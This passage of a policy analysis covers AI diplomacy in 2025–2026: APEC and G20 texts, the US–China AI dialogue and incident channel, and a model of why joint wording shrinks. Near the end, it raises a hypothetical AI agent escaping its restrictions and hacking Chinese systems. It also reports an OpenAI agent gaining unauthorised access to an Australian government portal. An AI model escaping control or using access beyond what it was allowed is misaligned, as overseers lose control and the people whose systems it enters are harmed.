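The verbs are mostly "encourage", "promote", "share" and "explore". No economy promised money to the others or set itself a target. The one new institution is an Asia-Pacific AI Center, and the leaders only "acknowledge" South Korea's decision to set it up. South Korea will pay for it and run it independently, so the other economies did not have to commit anything.

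The Initiative has a review procedure, which the AI summit declarations lack. Two APEC working groups, on the digital economy and on telecommunications, are to review progress at a joint meeting every year and carry out a final review in 2030. But the reviews consist mainly of sharing information. An economy can report that it has taken no action, and the leaders agreed in advance to respect "flexible implementation approaches".

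The leaders left out much of the vocabulary of earlier AI texts, including the words "safety", "risk", "human rights" and "governance", and said nothing about military AI, loss of control or export controls. They wrote of "secure, accessible and reliable" AI and of "challenges" in the digital landscape. APEC's digital ministers had been a little more direct in August 2025, when they spoke of reducing risks "related to safety, trust, reliability and accessibility" (APEC, 2025).

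Both governments could find their own policies in the Initiative. The United States got support for adoption, private investment and energy supply, and an acknowledgement that economies take "different approaches" to AI policy. China got a long section on capacity building and a passage encouraging projects that draw on local knowledge, culture and languages.

### The two Chengdu statements, July 2026

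China hosted APEC in 2026 and held the digital ministers' meeting in Chengdu on 23 July, six days after Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, chaired the meeting. The ministers' statement (APEC, 2026) has 18 paragraphs on connectivity, growth, skills, trust, investment and open source.

The ministers were most worried about online scams, which are a serious problem in several parts of the region. They expressed "deep concern" because scams threaten people's savings and weaken trust in the digital economy. They also acknowledged data breaches and the deliberate misuse of AI, and encouraged economies to share good practice in areas such as data protection and children's safety online. They did not discuss the dangers that the Bletchley signatories had considered most serious, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks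 and biological weapons, except to the extent that "deliberate misuse" covers them.

The ministers encouraged members to support open-source models and projects that "employ strong security assurance", while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property. The United States and China both favour open models for their own reasons, and the conditions suited American concerns about Chinese software. The ministers also encouraged voluntary sharing of AI knowledge and technology "on mutually acceptable terms". Developing countries could read this as support for receiving technology, while an American company could still refuse to share on terms it did not like.

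The next day China hosted a forum on AI in the same city. Officials from China, the United States, Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand took part, along with business representatives, according to MLex. APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) covers secure development, responsible adoption, an environment that favours innovation, and cooperation. It repeats the ministers' sentence on open source word for word. It also encourages members to "consider policies that address risks", but does not identify any. The only definite new step was to hold AI policy discussions during meetings of APEC's digital economy group.

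APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports that participants thought the challenge had shifted from developing more powerful models to turning AI into benefits for businesses and communities. Most APEC members use AI models that companies elsewhere have built, so this was a natural conclusion for the forum, even though the leading companies were still releasing stronger models every few weeks in the summer of 2026.

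### China's proposal for the leaders

China wanted the leaders to go further in Shenzhen in November. In *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu at the Opening Session*, Ma (2026) told senior officials on 27 August that China would circulate a first draft of a "Shenzhen Declaration" in late September. China also planned separate texts on a Pacific free trade area, connectivity, and "AI and the digital economy". The next day, APEC's *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount* (2026) listed AI among the outcomes China had proposed. At the same meeting, APEC's business advisory council asked for "innovation-friendly" approaches to AI that would help small firms.

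In mid-November, China was still seeking a declaration with practical results on AI (EconoTimes, *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week*, 2026). On 16 November, two days before the summit, APEC described the AI text as a Chinese proposal. The proposed text would encourage the use of AI in health care, education and energy, and call for "safe and trusted" development and action on digital divides (EconoTimes, *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda*, 2026).

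Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials' meetings, told reporters on 17 November that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI. He said they had discussed how to deploy AI safely and use it responsibly and, for the first time, the role of data in its growth (*APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He did not say what the consensus was. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before.

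### What the leaders adopted

The leaders adopted two texts that deal with AI on 19 November. The *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (Xinhua, 2026) is the summit's general document. The *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026) is one of three accompanying documents and covers innovation, while the other two cover trade and connectivity. In *Shenzhen APEC*, Singh (2026) considered it creditable that all 21 economies took part and adopted the outcome.

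Neither document has "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in its title. The statement (APEC, 2026) refers to "digital and emerging technologies" throughout and mentions AI only once, in the name of the 2025 Initiative. The same is true of the Outlook's section on innovation (APEC, 2026). The Chinese title, in Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026), refers only to "emerging technologies", so translation does not explain the omission.

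The leaders reused several phrases from earlier APEC texts and replaced "AI" in them:

| Earlier APEC wording | Shenzhen wording |
|---|---|
| "foundational AI knowledge" (Initiative, 2025) | "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" (statement) |
| "navigate the AI transition" (Initiative, 2025) | "navigating the digital and emerging technologies transition" (statement) |
| "deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" (Chengdu ministers, July 2026) | "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies" (Outlook) |

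No government appears to have explained the change. China's draft is not public, so it is unclear whether the title originally included "AI" and who, if anyone, asked for its removal. The leaders commended the Initiative by name in both documents, and the new term plainly includes AI. But the term also covers technologies as different as online payments and quantum computers, which makes every promise about it less specific.

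#### Kept, dropped and added

The substance of China's proposal, as APEC had described it, survived better than the name:

| In APEC's description of the proposal | In the adopted texts |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in health care, education and energy | All three sectors are there, with transport, agriculture and trade, but for "digital and emerging technologies" |
| Safe and trusted development of AI | No such call; the Outlook supports "human-centric innovation" and "responsible approaches" |
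| Action on digital divides | Kept in the Outlook; the statement promises better digital access and training |
| Benefits for people across the region | Kept in general terms |

The largest loss is the call for safe and trusted development. The statement mentions safety only in reference to health and safety at work, and it does not mention risk or trust. But in the Outlook, the leaders encouraged economies to address data breaches, scams and malicious misuse, and to strengthen trust in digital transactions. The ministers had raised these concerns in Chengdu, where they also wanted a "safe, secure, reliable, trusted and resilient" digital environment. The leaders left out "safe" when they returned to that subject. They also left the ministers' support for open-source models out of both the statement and the Outlook's section on innovation, although APEC's description of the Chinese proposal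 had not included it.

Employment gained the most prominence between the proposal and the leaders' statement. APEC's account of the proposal, as EconoTimes summarised it, did not mention jobs, but the leaders organised their statement around them. They said they would use technology to create good jobs, match workers with employers and help small firms. They also wrote "We will protect the rights of workers", which is unusually firm for APEC, though each economy can decide which rights that covers. APEC's working group on human resources will handle follow-up and report on it through senior officials' annual report. The 2025 Initiative had assigned follow-up to the digital groups.

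The general document also changed its name, from "Declaration" to "Outlook". Chinese officials had spoken of a Shenzhen Declaration until a few days before the summit, and the new name broke with custom, according to *APEC联合宣言一改惯例改称《展望》 重申维护供应链韧性* (2026), in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. APEC's web page for the document (2026) is still titled "2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration". The change has no legal effect, although "Outlook" sounds weaker. The leaders reaffirmed that APEC works on "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles", so a declaration would not have bound them either.

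As with AI, the leaders' wording avoided a dispute over the World Trade Organization, whose role they left out for the second year in a row, according to *APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the Outlook "ambitious, practical and comprehensive" in Xinhua's *APEC Shenzhen meeting new peak in Asia-Pacific economic cooperation* (2026). Such praise was to be expected from the host's minister. Singh was more reserved in his headline, "Hosting Success, Not Breakthrough".

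### The common ground

Every APEC text on AI covers the same few subjects: economic growth, skills, digital infrastructure, help for small firms, and the voluntary exchange of experience. Growth is the easiest to agree on, because both governments want it and AI is already producing some. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, told the leaders in Shenzhen that world trade was growing by 4.6 per cent, largely because of investment in AI, Castillo and Kurtenbach reported. Training is almost as easy to agree on, since no government opposes it and each can decide how much to spend.

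The dispute over chips could have made infrastructure harder to agree on, but APEC's members avoid that dispute by writing about investment, energy and connectivity. In the Outlook they recognised "the importance of transparency of measures that may affect trade or disrupt supply chains". That wording could cover both American chip controls and Chinese controls on rare earths, and governments are asked only to be open about them.

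None of these texts deals with military AI, but this is weak evidence of either country's position, because APEC is an economic forum and the G20 is mainly one. They also barely mention severe risk, which is stronger evidence because a model that helped criminals attack banks or ports would be an economic problem, and the G20 included safety in its principles in 2019. Xi raised human control with Trump in their separate meeting in Shenzhen, yet the leaders' statement on technology does not mention it.

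One argument for APEC is that its modest texts make it useful. Officials from both countries keep attending its working groups, where they can compare training schemes or ways of stopping scams without first agreeing on who should govern AI. The nonbinding G20 Principles also had some effect, since later G20 declarations kept returning to them. But those principles described how an AI system should behave, while the Shenzhen statement is almost entirely about how people should use the technology. It therefore offers no guidance to a government or company deciding whether a system is safe enough to release.

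### Miami and the Manchester Compact

The United States holds the G20 presidency for 2026. Trump announced in September 2025 that he would host the leaders at his Doral golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and later said that South Africa would not be invited. The administration's themes for the presidency are fewer regulatory burdens, affordable and secure energy supply chains, and new technologies. AI fits all three, so a text on it would probably emphasise growth and energy. The leaders had not met as of 6 December, so any prediction about what they will adopt is a guess.

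Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and has a more ambitious plan. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

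The two countries should have little trouble agreeing on beneficial use. China already calls for human control, and American officials might accept a general sentence on human control. Disclosure and independent checks would be harder to agree on. The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements between companies and the American government, and Chinese leaders have not offered to let outsiders inspect their companies' models. Both countries might accept "independent" checks by their own testing institutes, but one or both would probably refuse foreign or international inspectors.

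Britain also has to decide whether it wants a G20 declaration or a separate text that governments can choose to endorse. A G20 declaration would have the backing of both the United States and China, but either could have the parts on disclosure and checks removed. A separate text could keep those parts, but one of the two might not sign it, as happened in 2025 when the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement.

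## What Washington and Beijing have agreed between themselves

The United States and China have put very little about AI in writing between themselves, but two of their bilateral agreements are more specific than anything in the multilateral statements both have endorsed. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. Each time, they published separate accounts instead of a joint text.

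| Date | Place | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi agree that their governments will hold talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials hold the talks, without a joint text |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi agree on human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to a dialogue between their governments |
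| 20 September 2026 | New York | The two chief trade negotiators discuss AI |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | The two sides agree on a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi discuss AI again |

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation in Geneva. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Both governments called the meeting constructive. In their read-outs, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. US officials had told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over those restrictions.

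A second round never took place. The two governments were still discussing one in August 2024, when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing. Neither seems to have explained publicly why it did not happen, but the Americans had wanted a technical discussion of risk, while China had sent a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States and wanted to discuss chips.

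After the 2024 election, Trump replaced Biden, who had agreed to the talks with Xi. His administration was not obliged to continue them, and in early 2025 it was fighting a trade war with China. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese read-out listed AI among the promising fields for cooperation, but officials did not hold formal talks on it for almost another year.

### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

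Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima, during the 2024 APEC summit. According to the White House read-out, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese read-out contained the same point in closely matching terms. Both governments also reported that the leaders wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. These matching accounts are much better evidence of agreement than a promise that only one side reports.

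Each government got something it had asked for. The United States had made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, had urged China and Russia to do the same. "Prudence and responsibility" is the first of China's principles for military AI.

The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not earlier steps such as identifying an incoming missile or recommending a response. Under this wording, a president would still be in control even with only a few minutes to react to a warning produced by software and no time to check it. The leaders did not define control or provide a way for each side to check that the other maintains it. They also said nothing about AI in conventional weapons that could destroy the other side's nuclear forces.

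The Seoul Blueprint, a multilateral statement that China had declined to endorse two months earlier, also covers the steps that inform a nuclear decision. China therefore agreed with the United States on a narrower version of the principle than the one it had declined.

The two governments do not appear to have repeated the statement together since Trump returned to office. Congress wrote a related principle into the annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024, stating that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. China has kept calling for human control of weapons in general. In December 2025 the United States voted against resolution 80/23 and China abstained, but neither country thereby withdrew what Biden and Xi had said, since the resolution went further.

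### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reported that he and Xi wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had also agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo called the countries the "two leading AI powers" and said they needed to work together on developing and governing AI.

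DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* gathers comments from specialists who were unsure how much the new channels would deliver. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials were more hopeful, arguing that talks on AI safety would give Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China would presumably learn similar things about the United States, which gives each side a reason to be careful about what it says.

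By July the two governments were planning to hold their first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

The meeting took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to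 China* (2026). China had accepted the proposal by the end of the week.

China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism and described He and Bessent as the leads for each side, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by Chinese state television (央视新闻). Bessent and He have more authority than the officials who met in Geneva, and they meet regularly on other business. But the new forum puts AI on the same agenda as tariffs and rare earths, so a breakdown in the trade talks could end the AI talks as well.

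### Xi's visit to Washington, September 2026

Public concern about AI had grown in the weeks before Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and the heads of several of those companies then called for stricter regulation. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times article, Trump dismissed fears for humanity's survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed similar warnings as "fearmongering" to help the United States win it.

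The tone had changed by the time the presidents met. On 24 September Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The White House published its account of the results the next day, and China's State Council published its own on 26 September. The International Business Times article quotes the passages on AI from both:

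| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
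| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Apart from the name of the technology, the two versions are so close that officials must have worked from a common draft. The other differences are small; only the American wording would have allowed an exchange in October. Both refer to a "next" exchange, which implies that the two governments counted the New York meeting as the first.

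The two sides committed to exchanging views but did not say what either would do as a result. They did not define an incident or say how serious one has to be before a government reports it. Even so, the agreement goes further than the New Delhi declaration, which contains no procedure for one government to warn another.

On 28 September, China welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump was more reserved that month, saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on a later speech by Bessent.

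#### The memorandum on military crises

The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and crisis prevention between their armed forces, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page read-out. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the read-out as light on details. Both governments said they would speed up work on the subject.

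The Associated Press does not connect the memorandum with AI, and the two governments listed it separately from the incident channel, but it could still become relevant. If an American drone flown by software collided with a Chinese ship, Beijing would first want to know whether someone had ordered it, and officers would need a quick way to ask. The two armed forces have had rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014, but they wrote them with human crews in mind.

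### "Super Intelligence" and "AI"

Trump had said on social media that he disliked the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration replaced it with "super intelligence". Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word in a 2014 book. The White House, however, uses the term for all AI, including systems already on sale.

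The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China did not confirm this. Its Foreign Ministry said on 26 September that it "respects" Trump's change of name and "attaches importance" to it, as reported in CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but the State Council's text of the same day uses "AI" throughout. Xinhua, the state news agency, also used "AI" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). After the November meeting in Shenzhen, the Foreign Ministry used "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's remarks and "AI" when reporting Xi's.

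This solution let each president use his own word at home and let China avoid contradicting Trump. However, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could take "SI" literally and argue that the system involved was an ordinary chatbot. That argument would be weak because the matching texts plainly describe the same channel. The disagreement over names might also help explain why the APEC leaders in Shenzhen used neither term for the technology, though no government has said so.

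### The exchange planned for November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the two sides would share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue.

Chinese negotiators also planned to take up concrete questions in November, after running short of time in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to Chinese state television. The commentary proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

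It is unclear whether the exchange took place. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a caption in the Chinese business publication Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced a session by early December, or said who would lead it. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the session. They may also have decided that the presidents' conversation was enough, although the questions on the Chinese list are too technical for two presidents to settle.

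### Shenzhen and the declaration with Russia

Trump and Xi met on 19 November for the third time in 2026. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. It also reported Trump as saying that they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. The claim about guardrails needs better evidence, since the Chinese Foreign Ministry described no specific mechanism. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), the leaders also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

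President Vladimir Putin of Russia joined them the same day for a meeting of about 90 minutes. The three leaders issued a "Declaration toward Peace", in which they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They gave no timetable, and Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

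The declaration does not appear to mention AI. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, goes through it clause by clause for Newsweek and finds four main subjects: UN reform, the supply of refined fuel, the limits of international courts, and nuclear war. The wording on nuclear war goes back to a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

The sentence from Lima would have fitted easily into a text on nuclear risk. The United States and China had both accepted it already, so they could have repeated it without committing to anything new. Russia, which does not appear to have made the same promise, may be the reason it is missing. It may also be that nobody proposed it. Trump has shown little interest in continuing Biden's initiatives, and the three leaders' text was short, with few details on anything.

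If the promised nuclear dialogue happens, it could still cover AI. China has little reason to accept limits on its arsenal, because it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A promise to keep humans in control does not depend on the number of warheads, so it may be one of the easier subjects for the three to discuss.

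### What they will say alone and what they will say in company

On nuclear weapons and incidents, the two governments have gone further with each other than in any larger group. Testing may become another such subject. China did not join the ministers' plans in Seoul for testing methods that work across borders, but Bessent hopes to share methods with China. So far, only the American side has described this in any detail, in a speech to an American audience.

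The two governments have taken some other positions on AI only alongside other countries. At Bletchley Park both accepted a warning of "catastrophic" harm, and in other multilateral texts both have supported training for poorer countries and, in 2023 and 2024, human rights. None of this appears in the September 2026 passages on AI, probably because China's support for poorer countries wins it votes at the UN but gains it nothing from Washington, and because neither president has much interest in raising human rights with the other.

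Bilateral talks also avoid some of the objections that each side raises elsewhere. American officials say they oppose control of AI by international bodies, which have no role in talks between the two governments. For China, a two-way dialogue confirms that it is the equal of the United States in AI, which a declaration with 90 signatories does not. Neither side can be outvoted or made to accept wording that a third country wants.

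In both settings, however, they have avoided the subjects that matter most to their rivalry. They have not agreed to limit military AI, to let anyone inspect a company's models, or to change the rules on chips.

### The case for a channel between the two

According to the UN panel's figures, the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A precaution they agreed on would cover most of the systems that worry governments, which an agreement among the other 191 UN members would not do.

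A channel also lets one government explain its actions to the other during a crisis, which a declaration cannot do. The usual comparison is with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to explain that American aircraft in the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have mistaken the flight for an attack.

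Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose an AI agent at an American company escapes its restrictions and begins breaking into computers in China. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and could take it for a government operation. An early warning from Washington would give them another explanation and perhaps the technical details they need to stop the agent. Washington would have a strong reason to send the warning, because it would not want Beijing to retaliate for an intrusion the US government had not ordered.

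Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management could make stability between the countries "more durable and institutionalized" than it would be if the relationship rested on two leaders.

### The case that it is too thin to matter

So far the channel is mostly an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear how the governments would learn of an incident, since a company would normally discover it first.

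Each government also has good reasons not to report incidents. If a Chinese model got out of control inside a laboratory in Hangzhou and harmed nobody abroad, reporting it would reveal to Washington what Chinese researchers were building and where their safeguards had failed. So the channel is likely to work best for incidents that the other side would notice anyway. Both sides could learn more about how such systems fail from accidents that stay inside one country, but governments would most want to hide those accidents.

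China's record with crisis lines is discouraging. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have tended to withhold contact when relations are bad, which is when a crisis line is most useful. The Geneva talks on AI also show how easily such an arrangement can lapse after a change of government.

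A bilateral channel also leaves out all other countries. According to the International Business Times article, an agent from the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. Australia would have no place in the new channel, and nothing published so far indicates whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the incident. In its commentary, Yuyuan Tantian itself called for more countries to be heard, because the whole of society bears the consequences when a model fails.

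These objections to the channel as it stood in early December 2026 are strong, but most concern details that the two governments could still settle. If they each named an office, agreed on a short list of reportable events and exchanged a test message, they would have a working arrangement, which no AI summit has produced. It would still help a third country only if Washington or Beijing chose to pass a warning on.

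## How wording is changed so that both can accept it

When a text needs everyone's agreement, the government that wants the least usually decides how much goes into it. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious programme" in a 1980 study of fisheries agreements. Hovi and Sprinz set out his argument and its weak points in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006). Underdal assumed that a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, that governments judge a proposal by the consequences they expect, and that each cares only about its own gains. If they also consider the proposal purely on its own merits, they can adopt only what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

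### A worked example

Suppose a summit host drafts ten clauses. The United States accepts clauses 1 to 6 and China accepts clauses 4 to 9. Neither accepts clause 10, which would let foreign inspectors into AI laboratories.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| China | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
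| **Both** | – | – | – | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | – | – | – | – |
| A third country | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| **All three** | – | – | – | **yes** | **yes** | – | – | – | – | – |

Each government accepts six of the ten clauses, but their joint text can contain only the three that both accept. Two lists of six from the same ten clauses must share between two (6 + 6 − 10 = 2) and six, so three is near the low end of the range.

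The joint text contains less than Underdal's law alone would suggest. Hovi and Sprinz note that the law uses a single scale, from less cooperation to more. On that scale, everything the less willing government would accept stays in the text, because the other government would accept all of it and more. Here the two governments object to different things, so the joint text contains less than either would accept.

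The third country accepts seven clauses, more than either the United States or China, but adding it shortens the text from three clauses to two because it rejects clause 6. If it had accepted clause 6, the text would have stayed at three clauses. The text could not have grown, because the new country's consent does not remove an objection that the United States or China has already made. This point comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, whose theory of "veto players" Hovi and Sprinz compare with Underdal's law.

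Even if each country rarely objects, a large group is less likely to agree on a clause than a small one. Suppose each country has a 99 per cent chance of accepting any given clause, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* countries accept it is then 0.99 to the power *n*. On average, the 28 countries at Bletchley Park would all accept about 7.5 of every ten clauses, while the 90 countries that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists under the New Delhi declaration would all accept about four. This calculation exaggerates the effect because allies tend to object to the same things.

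### Getting round the limit

Governments can accept a clause they dislike in exchange for one they want. Suppose that under clause 3 governments would be asked to share the results of safety tests, and under clause 7 rich countries would be asked to pay for training in poorer ones. The United States values clause 3 at +3 and clause 7 at −1, while China values clause 3 at −1 and clause 7 at +3. Neither clause can pass alone, but if the host includes both, each government gains 2 and the text grows from three clauses to five.

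A trade can also involve something outside the text. Hovi and Sprinz write that in the 1980s Britain was the European Community member least willing to accept a directive limiting pollution from large power plants. Other members compensated the governments that had sided with Britain, and the British government, now isolated, gave way. Something similar may have happened in New Delhi. The United States and India signed their own declaration on AI the day before India published the summit text, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, and India had also joined the US-led Pax Silica group. Neither government appears to have described these agreements as a reward for anything in the summit text.

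The host can also make a clause vague enough for both governments to accept. Suppose clause 9 says that people must be able to stop any weapon at any time, and that China accepts this but the United States does not. If the host changes the requirement to "appropriate human control", both can accept it. The text then keeps a clause on the subject, but neither government has to treat its weapons any differently.

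The limit applies fully in APEC and the G20. At an AI summit it applies only if the host wants both countries on the list, because the host can publish a statement without them, as France did without the United States. Underdal later added that only indispensable parties have an effective veto. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which entered into force although the United States had rejected it.

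Hovi and Sprinz also found that requiring unanimity protects existing rules. If a rule stays in force until all governments agree to change it, its strongest supporter can block any change. This may be why the G20's AI principles still have their 2019 wording. Summit declarations lack this protection because each host starts a new document. Seoul's sentence on nuclear weapons could disappear from the A Coruña text without anyone having to repeal it.

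The order in which a chair presents proposals matters too. Suppose one government wants a strong text and another a weak one, but both prefer either to nothing. The government that dislikes the first text can reject it, knowing that the other will then settle for the second. Presenting the strong text first therefore leads to the weak one, and vice versa. At the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the sponsors began with a binding protocol and then moved to weaker proposals, an order that on this model favours the weaker result. But the model may not fit Russia, which seems to have been content with no mandate at all.

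### Five clauses compared

The table shows how five clauses changed across the texts on civil AI. The summit wording comes from the copies published by the UK Government, the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs. The UN column combines UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation with the General Assembly's 2024 texts.

| Clause | Bletchley, 2023 | UN texts, 2021 and 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
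|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | "risks of AI to information integrity" | "potential security aspects" |
| Human control | "appropriate human oversight" | People should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI | "human-centric" AI | AI "made to serve humanity" |
| Law and human rights | "human rights and fundamental freedoms" | No use of systems that cannot comply with human rights law | "human rights based" AI | "national sovereignty" |
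| Role of the UN | Only its Sustainable Development Goals | A scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Renewed support for both | "existing international and other initiatives" |
| Access for poorer countries | "help developing countries" build capacity | A whole resolution on capacity building | "assist developing countries" | Access for "all countries" |

The REAIM texts on military AI changed in a different pattern:

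| Clause | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "unintended escalation" | "arms race, miscalculation, escalation" | "loss of control or escalation" |
| Human control | "human oversight" | "human judgement and control over the use of force" | AI should "support, not replace" human judgement |
| Law and human rights | "international law" | Names the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law | Names humanitarian law and human rights law |
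| Role of the UN | Not mentioned | "Acknowledge" the UN's work | "Note" a UN report and two resolutions |
| Access for poorer countries | "especially developing countries" | "especially in developing countries" | "including for developing countries" |

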